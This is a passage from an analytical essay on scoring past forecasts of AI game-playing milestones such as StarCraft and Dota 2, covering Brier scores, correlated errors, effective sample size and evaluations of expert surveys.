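| Metaculus: no win over a top-ten player by November 30, 2023 | Wrong, if herO was in the top ten | Right | – |
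| 2022 survey: 50% by 2025 | Feasible | Not demonstrated | 0.25 |
| 2023 survey: at least 50% by 2033 | Feasible | Open | – |
| Polymarket, August 2026: 3% that Grok beats T1 in 2026 | Open until December 31 | Open until December 31 | – |

The 2022 date comes from Alexander's table. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* confirms that the 2023 survey kept every task from 2016, whether or not the survey team thought AI had achieved it. Each task in 2023 had about 250 estimates, roughly ten times as many as StarCraft had in 2016. StarCraft was not among the tasks respondents expected to take more than ten years.

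The outcome of Brundage's 50 percent forecast is the most disputed in the table, but the dispute doesn't affect its score, because a 50 percent forecast scores the same whether it is judged true or false. The verdict matters more for his other forecast, about deep learning in the StarCraft contest, which he called "barely false". He calculated an average score of 0.22 for his 2017 forecasts, and judging that one true would have lowered the average by about 0.02. He warned that readers could easily reach a different conclusion about his record by changing a few of his verdicts.

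The Metaculus forecast of an impressive StarCraft win has no single Brier score because it covers a range of dates. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, the community gave a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of a win by three successive dates, all of which came after AlphaStar's wins became public. Scored as separate forecasts, these get 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06. Someone who already knows the result could choose the date that makes the forecast look as bad or as good as they want, so a scorer should choose the date beforehand.

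### How much this reveals about skill

The table's 25 rows are not independent tests, because AlphaStar's wins in December 2018 affect about half of them. If DeepMind had hit a serious bug and needed another two years, Churchill would have looked wise and Brundage too optimistic, though their reasoning would have been the same.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information is left when forecasts tend to succeed or fail together:

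n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasts, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the number of independent forecasts that would be equally informative. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, n_eff is about 1.2. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but any high correlation gives a similar result, so the StarCraft record is closer to one test of forecasters than to ten.

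Even the clear failure on Dota 2 is limited evidence of overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 89 percent predictions fail about 11 percent of the time. An overconfident community whose 89 percent predictions came true only 60 percent of the time would miss 40 percent of the time, so one miss multiplies the odds that the community is overconfident in this way, rather than well calibrated, by about 3.6. That is a good reason to suspect overconfidence, but results from a second and third question would make the evidence much stronger.

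*Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards (2020)* similarly argues that the matches are impressive but produce few results that researchers can use to compare the strengths and weaknesses of different AI methods. Forecasters get even less from the matches, often only a yes-or-no result.

Levermore's 32 tasks are a better test, and he concluded that the experts had done fairly well. He compared their score of 0.21 with the 0.31 he got by randomly reshuffling their forecasts among the tasks once. That shuffle scored worse than average. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27 under his rules, which is still worse than the experts' score, so their ranking of the tasks had some value. But he also estimated that they expected about nine of the 32 tasks to happen, and someone who knew only that number and gave every task a 28 percent chance would have scored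 0.22. The rounding in his method may have reduced the experts' advantage.

These tasks are also related to one another, so a single product can change how accurate the whole survey looks. Zhang and colleagues tested the 2016 forecasts by simulating how many milestones AI should have reached by January 1, 2022. In about 95 percent of the simulations, AI reached at least as many as it had in reality, so the surveyed researchers looked too optimistic. Thirteen months later, Levermore found that AI had achieved slightly more tasks than the survey predicted. Some of the difference may come from stricter judging, but ChatGPT had also appeared in the meantime, and Alexander reports that his judges credited it with five new milestones.

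Alexander was impressed by the 2016 answers until he saw those from 2022. Respondents that summer expected the five milestones to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey closed. He suspects that many researchers give a medium-hard task a medium-sized number of years whenever someone asks. StarCraft partly fits this pattern. Its even-chance date moved four years, from 2021 to 2025, in the six years between the surveys, and it would have moved six if respondents had given the same number of years both times. But the 2022 respondents also had a good reason to choose a later date, because DeepMind had stopped working on the game.
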